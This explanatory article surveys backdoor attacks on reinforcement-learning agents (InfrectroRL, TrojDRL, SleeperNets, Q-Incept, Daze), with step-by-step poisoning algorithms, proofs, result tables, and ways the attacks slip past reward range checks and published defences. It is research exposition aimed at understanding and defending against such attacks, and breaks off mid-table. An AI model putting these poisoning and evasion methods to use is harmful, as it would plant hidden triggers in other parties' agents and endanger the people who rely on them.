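InfrectroRL, the second attack by Vyas and colleagues, happens after training. It edits a small share of the weights in someone else's trained policy so that the trigger activates a path through the network to the target action. The attacker could then upload the altered copy to a public repository under a name close to the original's. The edit takes minutes of computing and needs no training data. Because the attack poisons no training steps, it does not depend on rewards or on the agent's exploration. On the same six games, the attack success rate was 99% to 100%, and the edited policies kept 85% to 100% of their normal return. The attack also got past two published defences on the three games where the researchers tested them.

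## Why do fixed poisoned rewards fail on some tasks, and what do adaptive ones change?

TrojDRL's attacker gives the agent a reward of +1 for taking the target action in a triggered state and −1 for any other action, whatever the task. These rewards are enough in Breakout, where the agent can usually recover from one bad move. In tasks where one bad move loses the agent most of its future reward, a small bonus doesn't make up for the loss, and a large one can change how the agent behaves when no trigger is present. SleeperNets instead uses an adaptive reward, which the attacker calculates for each triggered step from the rewards the agent received afterwards.

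### How large a fixed bonus has to be

In their Q-Incept paper, Rathbun and colleagues use a small decision problem with two actions. The agent begins in a state called Start. Action a takes it to a state called Prosper, where it stays and earns +1 at every later step. The target action ends the episode with no reward. The return from a is γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ), or 99 when γ is 0.99, while the return from the target action is 0.

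Suppose the attacker adds the trigger to Start and replaces the reward for that step with +c for the target action and −c for a. The replacement covers a single step, so an agent that picks a still reaches Prosper and still collects its 99. In triggered Start, the returns are:

- target action: c
- action a: −c + 99

The target action is better only if c, the size of the poisoned reward, exceeds 49.5. With TrojDRL's rewards of ±1, the target action returns 1 and the alternative returns 98, so a well-trained agent ignores the trigger. The threshold rises with the discount factor γ, from 4.5 at γ = 0.9 to 499.5 at γ = 0.999, and grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

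Raising c causes another problem if the attacker spreads triggers over the whole run, because some of them appear in Prosper. Suppose that the agent stays in Prosper whatever it does, so it can take the target action there and collect +c without losing any reward. At a poisoning rate β, a step in Prosper is then worth 1 − β + βc on average instead of 1, which makes action a more attractive too. The agent now prefers the target action only if 2c > 99(1 − β + βc). At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, c has to exceed about 65. At 2%, it has to exceed about 4,850, and above roughly 2.02% no value of c works, because every increase in the bonus adds more to the return from a than to the gap in immediate rewards.

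The SleeperNets paper contains a similar counterexample, in which the agent can survive and earn c at every step. Rathbun and colleagues calculate that the target action yields a lower return than the alternative whenever γ is above 0.5. The usual definition of return discounts the later rewards by one more step, which raises the threshold to two thirds, still far below the usual γ of 0.99. They choose the task after the attacker has chosen c, so their proof shows that no single c works on every task. It leaves open whether a patient attacker could find a c that works on a given task.

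### A bonus that spoils normal play

The same paper gives a second counterexample, about stealth. Two routes lead from a starting state to a finish that gives the same reward either way. The fast route passes through one intermediate state and the slow route through two, so discounting makes the fast route better.

Suppose reaching the finish gives a reward of 1, γ is 0.99, the poisoning rate is 0.5% and c is 5. For simplicity, assume the trigger never appears at the finish. Without poisoning, the fast route returns 0.980 and the slow route 0.970. With poisoning, each state before the finish has a 0.5% chance of giving a bonus of 5, which adds 0.025 on average. The fast route now returns 1.005 and the slow route 1.020, because the slow route has one more state that can give a bonus. The agent learns to take the slow route in ordinary play, where the victim can see it.

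In this problem, the slow route earns a higher return roughly when βc exceeds (1 − γ) times the reward at the finish. An attacker who raises c to make the agent choose a low-return target action in one part of a task can therefore damage its behaviour in another.

*UNIDOOR* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) looked for this trade-off by running TrojDRL with different fixed rewards on 38 trojan designs across six tasks from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of practice environments. It scored each run by the harmonic mean of normal performance and performance on the trojan, which is low if either one is low. The scores swung widely or collapsed as the reward changed, and no single reward value worked on all the designs. As the poisoned reward grows, normal performance tends to fall and attack success tends to rise, as the two counterexamples suggest.

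### Cancelling the future

The fixed bonus fails in Start because of the 99 that follows action a. SleeperNets' solution is to subtract whatever follows. If s′ is the next state and V(s′) its value under the current policy, the reward for a triggered step becomes

- 1 − γV(s′) if the agent took the target action
- 0 − γV(s′) if it took any other

The return from the step is this reward plus γV(s′), so the future cancels and leaves 1 or 0. In triggered Start:

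| Action | Discounted value of the next state | Poisoned reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target action | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Action a | 99 | −99 | 0 |

The target action now wins at any discount factor without tuning, but this takes a reward of −99 in a task whose normal rewards are 0 and 1. The rewards for the two actions differ by 100, about the same as the gap of 99 that a fixed attacker needs with ±49.5. Adaptive poisoning therefore needs about as large a gap, but it finds the size automatically. In some states its rewards are far larger in magnitude than necessary. In triggered Prosper, where the choice of action doesn't affect the future, a fixed reward of ±1 would be enough, but the adaptive rule gives −98 for the target action and −99 for anything else.

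The attacker also has to correct the reward of the step before a triggered state. A triggered Start is now worth at most 1, while an ordinary Start is worth 99. Without a correction, the agent would learn to avoid moving to Start, because Start is sometimes triggered. To prevent this, the attacker adds γV(s) − γV(δ(s)) to the reward of the preceding step, where s is the normal state and δ(s) its triggered version. If the policy always takes the target action in triggered Start, the correction is 0.99 × 99 − 0.99 × 1 = 97.02. The preceding step then returns 97.02 + 0.99 × 1 = 98.01, the same as it would with no trigger. On the two routes to the finish, the correction cancels whatever a triggered state adds, and the returns go back to 0.980 and 0.970.

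### What the theory guarantees

Rathbun and colleagues prove two lemmas and two theorems about a task poisoned in this way.

The first lemma is that the value of a triggered state, under any policy, equals the probability that the policy takes the target action there. To prove it, write out the value as an average over actions and next states:

V(δ(s)) = Σₐ π(a | δ(s)) · E[ 1[a = a⁺] − γV(s′) + γV(s′) ]

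Here a⁺ is the target action, 1[a = a⁺] equals 1 if the agent takes it and 0 otherwise, and E averages over the next states. The two terms in V(s′) cancel for every next state. Only a⁺ scores 1, so the remaining sum over actions equals π(a⁺ | δ(s)).

With adaptive poisoning, a triggered state is worth p if the policy takes the target action with probability p. The advantage of the target action is then 1 − p, and that of every other action is −p. In TrojDRL's weak attack, these advantages are 2 − 2p and −2p, but only if we ignore later rewards. Adaptive poisoning makes it valid to ignore them, so a triggered step becomes a one-step game in which the target action is always best.

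According to the second lemma, every normal state has the same value in the poisoned task as in the original, again under any policy. Once the correction has cancelled the effect of triggers, the difference between the two values at any state equals γ times an average of the differences at the states that can follow it. The largest difference is therefore at most γ times itself, and since γ is below 1, it must be zero. For tasks of fixed length, Rathbun and colleagues prove the same result by working backwards from the last step.

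By the theorems, a policy is optimal in the triggered states of the poisoned task if and only if it takes the target action there with probability 1. It is optimal in the normal states if and only if it is optimal for the original task. An algorithm that finds an optimal policy for the poisoned task therefore achieves both of the attacker's aims.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- Triggered states never occur naturally, and each one corresponds to exactly one normal state.
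- The attacker knows the exact value of every state under the current policy. These values change with every update.
- The victim's algorithm converges to an optimal policy. Deep reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee this, and the theorems describe the best policy without saying how quickly, or whether, training will reach it.

The last assumption is the hardest to meet. In the Start problem, a competent agent almost never ends the episode on purpose, so its recorded play contains few examples of the target action for the attacker to reward. The proof also treats a state and its triggered version as unrelated, but the same neural network has to handle both, and they may differ by only a few pixels.

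### The algorithm

SleeperNets approximates the adaptive rule with values taken from finished episodes.

1. The policy plays an episode, and the attacker leaves it alone.
2. The attacker picks a random set of steps, as many as the poisoning rate allows.
3. For each chosen step t, the attacker adds up the discounted rewards from that step to the end of the episode, which gives an estimate V̂(sₜ). The same sum from the next step gives V̂(sₜ₊₁).
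4. The attacker adds the trigger to the stored observation and sets the reward to +c for the target action or −c for any other, minus αγV̂(sₜ₊₁).
5. The attacker adjusts the reward of step t − 1 to hide the change from it.
6. The victim's algorithm trains on the edited record.

The estimate in step 3 is a Monte Carlo estimate, which uses one sampled outcome in place of the average over all possible outcomes. It is correct on average but noisy, because the same move on the same road might be followed by a crash in one episode and not in another.

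Rathbun and colleagues added c and α to relax the theoretical rule. The parameter α sets how much of the future return the attacker cancels. At α = 1 the attacker cancels all of it, and at α = 0 the triggered step gets an ordinary fixed reward. In the Start problem, the target action is the best choice when c exceeds 49.5 × (1 − α). This threshold is 49.5 at α = 0 and 24.75 at α = 0.5, and at α = 1 any positive c is enough. Larger values of α and c make the attack stronger but distort the rewards more, and Rathbun and colleagues suspect this distortion can make it harder for a network to generalise.

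The pseudocode for step 5 does not match the theory. It changes the earlier reward to rₜ₋₁ − γrₜ + γV̂(sₜ), where rₜ is the poisoned reward. This cancels the triggered step's immediate reward but not the rewards that follow it, which V̂(sₜ) already includes, so they count twice. In the Start problem, the step before Start would appear to be worth about 196 instead of 98. The Q-Incept paper uses rₜ₋₁ − γ(rₜ − the old reward), which leaves the earlier step's return unchanged. Most of the trained agents in the SleeperNets experiments played normally, so the experiments may have used the correct form, or the error may have done little harm on so few steps.

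### Results on six tasks

Rathbun and colleagues compared SleeperNets with the weak version of TrojDRL on agents trained with PPO. They also tested a version of BadRL, but on every task its policies took the target action less often than those trained under the other two attacks. The tasks were Breakout, Q*bert, a car-racing game, highway merging, a wheeled robot that drives to a goal past obstacles, and a simulated Bitcoin market. They chose target actions that could do a lot of damage at the wrong moment, such as turning right in the racing game, where the car spins out easily, or betting everything on a fall in Bitcoin's price during a boom.

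Attack success is how likely the policy is to take the target action when the trigger is added to every observation in a recorded ordinary episode. The table gives averages and standard deviations (±) over three training runs. Return is a percentage of a clean policy's return, capped at 100%.

| Task | Poisoning rate | SleeperNets success | TrojDRL success | SleeperNets return | TrojDRL return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
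| Breakout | 0.03% | 100% ± 0 | 99.8% ± 0.1 | 100% ± 24.1 | 97.7% ± 12.2 |
| Q*bert | 0.03% | 100% ± 0 | 98.4% ± 0.5 | 100% ± 12.9 | 100% ± 10.2 |
| Bitcoin trading | 0.005% | 100% ± 0 | 97.5% ± 0.5 | 100% ± 18.5 | 100% ± 13.4 |
| Safety Car (robot) | 0.5% | 100% ± 0 | 86.7% ± 3.3 | 96.5% ± 25.4 | 81.3% ± 30.9 |
| Car Racing | 0.5% | 100% ± 0 | 73.0% ± 46.7 | 97.0% ± 6.3 | 26.6% ± 26.1 |
| Highway Merge | 0.5% | 100% ± 0 | 57.2% ± 29.0 | 99.0% ± 0.4 | 91.4% ± 3.6 |

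The rates are upper limits, because the attackers skipped poisoning whenever the trojan was already working perfectly.

Fixed rewards did well on tasks where the target action does only short-lived harm. Rathbun and colleagues point out that in the Bitcoin task, the agent can reverse a bad trade the next day and risks only one day's price change. Highway Merge is closer to the Start problem, because merging right at the wrong time can cause a collision, which ends the episode.

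Car Racing shows the fixed attacker's dilemma most clearly, because neither c = 5 nor c = 10 produced a usable trojan. With c at 5, TrojDRL's policies kept 96.2% of a clean policy's return but took the target action only 18.1% of the time. With c at 10, the setting in the table, they took the target action far more often but drove badly without the trigger.

Three runs per setting are few for results that vary this much. An average of 73.0% with a standard deviation of 46.7 is what two runs at 100% and one at 19% would produce, so the trojan seems to have worked fully in some runs and hardly at all in others.

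The table also reports each attack at its best setting, and SleeperNets had more settings to choose from. On most tasks, Rathbun and colleagues tried two values of c for TrojDRL, and two values of c and three of α for SleeperNets. This made little difference to attack success on Breakout and Safety Car, where SleeperNets reached 100% in all six settings. But its return on Safety Car ranged from 73.6% to 96.5% across those settings, with standard deviations between 25 and 43. TrojDRL's 81.3% falls inside that range, so the table is weak evidence that SleeperNets achieves a higher return on that task.

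### Adaptive rewards or finished episodes?

SleeperNets differs from TrojDRL in two ways at once, because it adapts the rewards and also edits episodes after they have ended. Setting α to 0 turns off the first of these on the triggered step. The full results in the conference version of the paper, by Rathbun and colleagues, give SleeperNets' success rates on the two hardest tasks at each value of α:

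| Task | c | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Racing | 5 | 23.2% | 29.1% | 97.1% |
| Car Racing | 10 | 22.3% | 73.7% | 100% |
| Highway Merge | 5 | 28.5% | 33.1% | 33.5% |
| Highway Merge | 10 | 83.5% | 78.0% | 99.3% |

In Car Racing, SleeperNets implanted the trojan only when it adapted the poisoned rewards to cancel the effect of future rewards. With fixed rewards, its policies took the target action less than a quarter of the time, well below TrojDRL's 73.0% at the same c of 10. Editing finished episodes still protected normal play, as these policies kept 98.4% of the normal return, compared with 26.6% for TrojDRL's.

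On Highway Merge, a fixed reward was enough as long as it was large. Rathbun and colleagues ran both attacks there at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, with α at 0 and a range of values for c:

| c | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SleeperNets success | 83.6% | 98.9% | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |
| TrojDRL success | 4.3% | 11.4% | 30.6% | 57.2% | 56.7% |
| SleeperNets return | 97.8% | 99.4% | 98.6% | 98.7% | 98.9% |
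| TrojDRL return | 98.2% | 94.7% | 95.1% | 90.4% | 90.8% |

The 100% result for Highway Merge in the six-task comparison apparently comes from a run of this kind, with α at 0. Rathbun and colleagues explain that the attack had already succeeded there with c at 30 and 40, so they tested the other values of α only with much smaller rewards. The headline result on the task where TrojDRL had the most trouble therefore seems not to depend on an adaptive reward on the triggered step.

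Policies on Highway Merge earn about 15 per episode in the Q-Incept experiments. By the arithmetic of the Start problem, an action that ends the episode therefore loses at most about 15, and a fixed c should start to work at around 7.5. The SleeperNets results with α at 0 are roughly consistent with this, at 28.5% for c = 5 and 83.5% for c = 10. TrojDRL reached only 4.3% at c = 10, so something other than the size of its bonus limited it. The likely causes are the timing of its triggers and the uncorrected reward of the preceding step.

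Because of that correction, SleeperNets is not a purely fixed-reward attack even when α is 0. Rathbun and colleagues write that the attacks change rewards by the same amount when α is 0, which is true of the triggered step. But when c is 40, the correction also changes the preceding reward by nearly 40, and TrojDRL does not change that reward.

Poisoning more steps does not always help. On Highway Merge, with c at 40 and α at 0, SleeperNets had a success rate of only 1.1% when it poisoned 0.1% of steps, but poisoning 0.25% was enough. At 5%, the trojan still worked almost perfectly, but the average return dropped to 77.4% of a clean policy's, with a standard deviation of 36.3.

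The Highway Merge results at α = 1 and c = 5 go against the theory, which implies that any positive c should be enough when α = 1. The average of 33.5%, with a standard deviation of 57.7, suggests that the trojan took hold in one of three runs. A small reward gap that is enough for a perfect learner may be too weak for a real one, which has noisy value estimates and sees few triggered steps.

### Later tests and another way to adapt

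In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun and colleagues compared the attacks again on four Atari games, this time reporting five runs per setting and a poisoning rate of 0.3%. SleeperNets took the target action 100% of the time in all four, against 88.2% to 98.6% for TrojDRL. Its average return was below a clean policy's in Q*bert and Pacman and above it in Frogger and Breakout, but all four differences were within about one standard deviation. The TrojDRL success rates for Q*bert and Breakout are probably not new measurements. They match those in the SleeperNets paper to the decimal, including the standard deviations, although that paper used a tenth of the poisoning rate, three runs and, in Breakout, a different target action. Frogger and Pacman provide independent evidence. TrojDRL reached 95.7% and 98.6% there, and such a small gap is expected when the attacker can use rewards of any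 size and the poisoning rate is relatively high.

Ma and colleagues object that SleeperNets still needs expert knowledge of each task. The settings in the SleeperNets paper give this some support, since c ranged from 0.05 for Bitcoin trading to 40 for Highway Merge. In Ma and colleagues' own attack, UNIDOOR, the attacker tracks the agent's normal performance and the attack success rate throughout training. The attacker holds off poisoning at the start, because the trojan is easier to learn than the real task and could keep the agent from learning it. The attacker then raises or lowers the poisoned reward in small, infrequent steps based on these two measures, whereas SleeperNets computes a separate reward for each triggered step. Ma and colleagues tested UNIDOOR on 11 tasks with 53 trojan designs and three learning algorithms, and report that it beat the earlier attacks they compared it with.

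Rathbun and colleagues say the main limitation of SleeperNets is the size of its poisoned rewards. The formula puts no limit on them, so a victim who scans for outliers could notice a −99 among zeros and ones. If the victim's training code clips rewards to the normal range, the −99 would become 0, and in triggered Start the target action would have a return of 1 while action a would have a return of 99.

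## Can the attack succeed if rewards must stay in their normal range?

An attacker who changes only rewards has no guarantee of success if the rewards must stay within the task's normal range. Many victims impose this limit for reasons other than security. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato showed that the attacker can regain the guarantee by also changing the record of which action the agent took.

### Clipping and the range check

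*The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) reports that the standard PPO code for Atari games turns every positive reward into +1 and every negative reward into −1. This makes it easier to use one learning rate across games whose scores vary greatly. For robot tasks, the code divides each reward by a running measure of how much rewards vary, then clips the result, usually to between −10 and 10. The post found no clear evidence that this clipping helps robots learn. A later paper, *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (2026), reports that capping the velocity term in the reward restored much of the performance that training had lost without the cap on a two-link pendulum and a robot arm.

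Clipping shrinks a large poisoned reward only if it happens after the tampering. The Atari rule is in a wrapper around the game, which clips each reward before the agent's program stores it. It would therefore shrink large rewards from a tampered game, but not those an intruder writes into the stored records. To limit those, the victim has to clip or check the rewards again just before the policy update.

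The check takes one line of code, which flags any reward below the task's minimum, L, or above its maximum, U. Unpoisoned rewards never fall outside these limits, so the check raises no false alarms as long as the victim knows L and U. In Q\*bert, where rewards lie between 0 and 1, Rathbun and colleagues recorded poisoned rewards from −5 to +6 when they ran TrojDRL and SleeperNets without limiting the rewards, so the check would expose both attacks.

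They therefore require every poisoned reward to lie between L and U, a condition called bounded rewards. This is stricter than the usual Atari clipping. A game that never gives a negative reward has L = 0, so even TrojDRL's original poisoned reward of −1 breaks the condition.

### Why the earlier attacks lose their guarantee

If rewards must lie between 0 and 1 in the Start problem, the strongest attack gives a reward of 1 for the target action and 0 for action a. The target action is then worth 1 and action a is worth 99. Fixed and adaptive rewards give the same result here, and both fail whenever the discount factor γ is above one half.

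Forcing the agent to take the target action doesn't change either value. If the attacker forces it on half of the visits to triggered Start and the agent picks a on the rest, the critic's estimate for the state settles near the average, 50. The advantage is then −49 on the forced steps and +49 on the others, so forcing only gives the agent more evidence that the target action is bad.

Clipping can weaken adaptive rewards more than fixed ones. SleeperNets' full correction sets the reward for the target action to 1 minus the discounted future return. When that return is above 1, the reward is negative and gets clipped to 0, the same reward every other action gets, so it no longer favors the target action. A fixed reward would still give 1 for the target action and 0 for the others.

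*Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) had already shown a similar limit for attacks without a trigger, which aim to make the agent follow a chosen policy in every state. The attacker may interfere only when the agent departs from that policy. If rewards can take any size, changing rewards is enough. If they must lie between 0 and 1, changing rewards alone fails on some tasks, and so does changing actions alone. An attacker who changes both can steer any sufficiently efficient learning algorithm to any policy, and the total tampering grows only with roughly the square root of the number of episodes.

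In the combined attack, when the agent picks an action other than the attacker's target, the attacker executes the target action instead and reports a reward of 0. The agent's record still shows its own choice, so the agent attributes the poor result to that choice. TrojDRL's forced actions don't have this effect, because the agent learns the real consequences of the action that was played.

### Adversarial inception

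Rangi and colleagues' attack makes every alternative look worse than the target action. Adversarial inception, which Rathbun and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, instead makes the target action look as good as the best alternative. It attributes a good outcome that another action produced to the target action in a triggered state.

They first define an idealised poisoned task. In a triggered state δ(s), the action that takes effect is

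- the action with the highest Q-value in the ordinary state s, if the agent chose the target action a⁺
- the agent's own action, if it chose anything else

The original task's rules then determine the next state from the action that took effect. As usual, the attacker adds the trigger to that state with probability β, the poisoning rate.

The reward depends on r, the reward for the action that took effect, and on r̂, the reward one step earlier:

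- min[r + (r̂ − L)/γ, U] if the agent chose a⁺
- max[r − (U − r̂)/γ, L] otherwise

The limits depend on the earlier reward r̂ because the attacker adjusts it to cancel the attack's effect on the previous step's return. A bonus of b in the triggered state adds γb to that return, so the attacker subtracts γb from r̂. The earlier reward can fall by at most r̂ − L before it leaves the range, so b can't exceed (r̂ − L)/γ. A penalty for other actions lowers the return, so the attacker raises r̂ instead, and the penalty can't exceed (U − r̂)/γ.

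In triggered Start, the target action now leads to Prosper, as a does, and can also earn a bonus of 1:

| Action | Bounded rewards only | Bounded rewards and forced actions | Adversarial inception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target action | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Action a | 99 | 99 | 99 |

The return of 100 assumes that the step before Start earned a reward of 1. If that step earned 0, the formula allows no bonus and the limit L rules out any penalty for action a, so both actions return 99.

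Rathbun and colleagues prove two theorems about this task. The first is that the target action is the best action in every triggered state, whatever policy the agent follows elsewhere. Their proof shows only that it is at least as good as any other action, and it drops the limits U and L from the reward formula for simplicity. With the limits, ties like the one in Start can occur, and a policy that ignored the trigger there would still be optimal.

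The second theorem is that a policy is optimal in the ordinary states of the poisoned task if and only if it is optimal in the original task. The proof uses two facts. Every policy is worth at least as much in the poisoned task as in the original, because replacing its action with the best one never lowers its value. An optimal policy is worth the same in both, because it already chooses the best action.

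Suppose a policy is optimal in the poisoned task, but another policy has a higher value in the original task. The second policy's value in the poisoned task is at least its value in the original, while the first policy has the same value in both. The second policy would therefore also have a higher value in the poisoned task, which contradicts the first policy's optimality there. The published proof of the converse applies the first of these facts in the wrong direction, but comparing the policy with one that is optimal in the poisoned task fixes the proof.

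Like the SleeperNets theorems, these assume that triggered states never occur naturally and that the victim's algorithm finds an optimal policy. They also assume that the set of actions is finite.

### The Q-Incept algorithm

A real attacker doesn't know the true Q-values, and under the assumed level of access cannot change what the environment does after an action. Q-Incept therefore imitates the idealised task by editing records:

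1. The agent plays an episode without interference.
2. The attacker notes the lowest and highest rewards seen so far and uses them as L and U.
3. The attacker scores each step with a Q-network of their own, by subtracting the policy's average estimated value from the estimated value of the action taken. A positive score marks a good move.
4. The attacker draws as many steps as the poisoning rate allows, favouring those whose scores are far from zero in either direction.
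5. On each chosen step, the attacker adds the trigger to the stored observation. If the score is positive, the attacker also replaces the stored action with the target action.
6. The attacker sets the reward to U if the stored action is now the target action and to L if it is not, then adjusts the previous reward to compensate, keeping it within the range.
7. The victim trains on the edited record, and the attacker updates the Q-network on the agent's clean experience.

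Suppose a driving agent goes straight and stays on the road. The attacker edits the record to show that the trigger was in view and the agent turned right, with a good outcome. If the agent later sees the trigger on a left bend, it turns right and leaves the road.

The attacker can also use steps with very negative scores. If the agent made a bad move other than the target action, the attacker leaves the move in the record and adds the trigger, so the agent learns that ignoring the trigger leads to bad outcomes.

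Rewriting actions also adds examples of a harmful target action, which a competent agent's own records lack. The attacker poisons nothing during the first 4% to 10% of training, because an untrained Q-network would choose which steps to poison almost at random.

The second step alone is not new. In *TooBadRL* (2025), the attacker can set the bonus to the largest reward seen early in training, which also keeps it on the task's usual scale. The attacker can also force the agent to take the target action, but the action still has its real consequences, so in the Start problem it would still be worth 1, compared with 99 for the alternative.

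Q-Incept departs from the theory by setting the triggered reward to the full U or L, regardless of the earlier reward. Rathbun and colleagues found that this raised the attack success rate and left the agent's return about the same. However, it also means the attacker can't always hide the change. If the triggered reward rises from 0 to 1 and the earlier reward was 0, the earlier reward should be corrected to −0.99, but the limit keeps it at 0. The state before the trigger then looks better than it is.

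### Results on seven tasks

Rathbun and colleagues tested the three attacks on PPO agents under bounded rewards, with five training runs per setting. They used four Atari games, CAGE-2 (a simulation in which the agent defends a computer network), and the Highway Merge and Safety Car tasks from the SleeperNets experiments. The table gives average attack success rates at the higher of the two poisoning rates they tried on each task.

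| Task | Target action | Poisoning rate | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | Move right | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Frogger | Move down | 0.3% | 100% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Pacman | Do nothing | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Breakout | Do nothing | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Safety Car | Accelerate | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |
| CAGE-2 | Do nothing | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
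| Highway Merge | Merge right | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

The limit on rewards seems to explain most of the earlier attacks' sharp drop in success on Frogger. With unlimited rewards and the same poisoning rate, the same group measured success rates of 100% for SleeperNets and 95.7% for TrojDRL.

The gap on Frogger was smaller at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, where Q-Incept reached 89.5%, SleeperNets 45.9% and TrojDRL 44.0%. SleeperNets and TrojDRL became less effective with more poisoning, possibly because under bounded rewards, each extra triggered step also shows the agent the real consequences of the target action. On Pacman at 0.1%, Q-Incept averaged 60.1% and TrojDRL 48.9%, but with standard deviations of 46.1 and 30.3, the two are hard to tell apart.

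The comparison may also understate what SleeperNets could do. Rathbun and colleagues ran it with the full correction for future return, to maximize its changes to the rewards. Under clipping, that setting often gives the target action no advantage, so SleeperNets might have done better without the correction. The setting can't be the whole explanation, though, since SleeperNets reached 100% on Breakout with it.

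Q-Incept's policies played normally without the trigger. They averaged 18,381 on Q\*bert, 392 on Frogger, 583 on Pacman and 461 on Breakout at the rates in the table. Clean agents that Rathbun and colleagues trained for the same number of steps in a later paper averaged 17,322, 380, 629 and 477, respectively. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

Q-Incept can also work at much lower poisoning rates on some tasks. On Q\*bert it reached 98.3% attack success with 0.03% of steps poisoned, the rate at which SleeperNets had reached 100% with unlimited rewards. At 0.01%, its success fell to 21.1%. On CAGE-2 it needed to poison at least 1% of steps, and at 0.5% its success was only about 30%.

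### The two hardest tasks

Highway Merge was the hardest environment to attack, and Rathbun and colleagues give three reasons. Its rewards are all positive, so the attacker can't penalise the agent for ignoring the trigger. The agent learns the task very quickly, within 100,000 steps, which leaves the attacker little time to train a Q-network. And a crash ends the episode, so an agent that merges at the wrong moment loses all the rewards it would have earned afterwards.

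They tested the second reason by giving the attacker a Q-network already trained on the task, which raised the average success rate from 61.6% to 93.4%. Poor value estimates therefore explain much of the shortfall, but an attacker would need access to the victim's task beforehand to get better ones. With the reward limit, the attack still used a poisoning rate of 10%, twenty times the 0.5% that SleeperNets needed on the same task with unlimited rewards.

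Rathbun and colleagues are less sure why CAGE-2 is hard. They suspect it is because the task has many possible actions and doing nothing is a poor choice in every state. When they ran Q-Incept on it with the same choice of steps and the same rewards but without replacing any actions, the attack success rate stayed below 5%. This is the clearest evidence that the attack succeeds because it replaces actions, although they tested this on only one task.

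Q-Incept reached 92.6% against DQN on Q\*bert at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and 88.5% at 1%, with returns close to a clean agent's. DQN reuses old steps for a long time, so edits made early in training can become outdated as the policy and the attacker's Q-network change. The attacker therefore edited the steps after DQN drew them from its replay memory, which requires access at a later point in the victim's program.

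### What rewriting actions costs the attacker

With unlimited rewards, the SleeperNets attacker could leave actions unchanged and avoid the added risk of detection that Rathbun and colleagues had warned of, but when rewards are bounded, the attacker has to accept at least some of that risk.

Q-Incept avoids one part of it, because the agent is never forced to take an action. But some of the stored actions differ from those the environment carried out. On most tasks, the attacker changed the action on about half of the poisoned steps, or about 0.15% of all stored actions at a poisoning rate of 0.3%. On CAGE-2, the share of poisoned steps with a changed action rose to about 87% by the end of training. A victim who logs the actions sent to the environment, somewhere the attacker can't reach, could find every change by comparing the log with the training data.

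The altered rewards can also reveal the attack, even though they pass the range check. The formula Rathbun and colleagues use to correct the earlier step can produce values that a clipped Atari game never gives, although they describe the altered rewards as indistinguishable from natural ones. For example, if the earlier step earned 1 and the attack raises the triggered reward from 0 to 1, the earlier reward becomes 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which a check for exact values would flag.

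A more thorough victim could recompute the rewards. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun et al.) points out that rewards are easy to verify because they are single numbers and usually deterministic. To recompute them, the victim would need a trustworthy copy of the game's state.

Running a second network also takes time. On Q\*bert, training ran at 730 steps per second with Q-Incept, about 30% slower than the 1,038 with SleeperNets. A victim who knows how fast training should run might notice, though Rathbun and colleagues expect that an attacker could reduce the delay by training the Q-network in parallel.

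Defences applied after training look for the trigger in the observations, so they work the same way whether or not the poisoned rewards were bounded. Rathbun and colleagues showed that an attacker can defeat one published defence of this kind by adapting the trigger to it.

*ORAN-DEFEND* tested another such defence on a version of Q-Incept adapted to mobile networks. Its filter keeps only the main patterns of variation in normal network readings. The filter restored all of the lost return when the trigger lay outside those patterns, but only 0.1% when the trigger altered the same readings the policy relies on. In the second case, a neural network trained to reconstruct clean readings restored 96.0%.

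## Can a trojan be planted without touching rewards?

Q-Incept keeps poisoned rewards within the task's normal range, but the attacker still has to read the rewards and overwrite some of them. A simulator's author often can't do either. Rathbun and colleagues designed Daze (ICLR 2026) for that case. It changes which actions the simulator carries out so that the victim's own reward calculation favours the target action.

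### Where the reward comes from

MuJoCo's users define a task by writing a reward function. The Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* documentation gives a typical one for a simulated two-legged runner. The reward at each step is the robot's forward speed minus 0.1 times the sum of the squares of its six motor commands. If the robot moves 0.1 metres in a 0.05-second step with every command at full strength, the reward is 2 − 0.6 = 1.4.

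The task code calculates this from the robot's position before and after the step, which MuJoCo supplies, and the agent's action. Someone who had tampered only with MuJoCo would see the positions and the motor commands but not the 1.4. They also couldn't predict it, because users can change both weights in the formula or write a different formula.

Rathbun and colleagues therefore assume an attacker who doesn't know the task, the rewards or the learning algorithm, and can't query the policy for its action in a given state. The attacker can add patterns to the states that the simulator returns and can replace the agent's action with another. The physics stays accurate, and all the tampering happens in the inner loop.

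This rules out any method that relies on knowing which actions are good in a particular task. Daze instead relies on the fact that acting at random works badly in almost every task.

### How Daze works

1. On an ordinary step, the simulator carries out the agent's action. With probability β, the poisoning rate, it adds the trigger to the state it returns.
2. If the agent answers the trigger with the target action, the simulator doesn't carry that action out. It returns the same state without the trigger, and the agent chooses again.
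3. If the agent answers with anything else, the simulator carries out a random action instead, and keeps doing so for the next few steps whatever the agent chooses. In the Atari tests this lasts eight steps. The simulator marks the states in this stretch, called dazed states, with a pattern of their own, such as noise.
4. The agent then regains control.

During training, the simulator doesn't perform the target action in a triggered state, so the agent never experiences its real consequences. The action looks safe only because of this, but the robot or game will perform it once the policy is in use.

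Q-Incept creates a similar false impression by editing the record after an episode. Daze doesn't need to edit it. The stored states, actions and rewards are the ones the agent and its environment actually exchanged, so a range check on the rewards would find nothing abnormal.

### The theory behind it

In any state, the best action is better than the average over all actions, unless every action is equally good. Rathbun and colleagues call a policy "reasonable" if, in every state, it does better than picking one action at random and following the policy from then on. They assume that any optimal policy for the task is reasonable.

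Their idealised version of the poisoned task works as follows, where p is the chance that a dazed agent stays dazed for another step:

| Current state | Agent's action | Action the simulator carries out | Next state |
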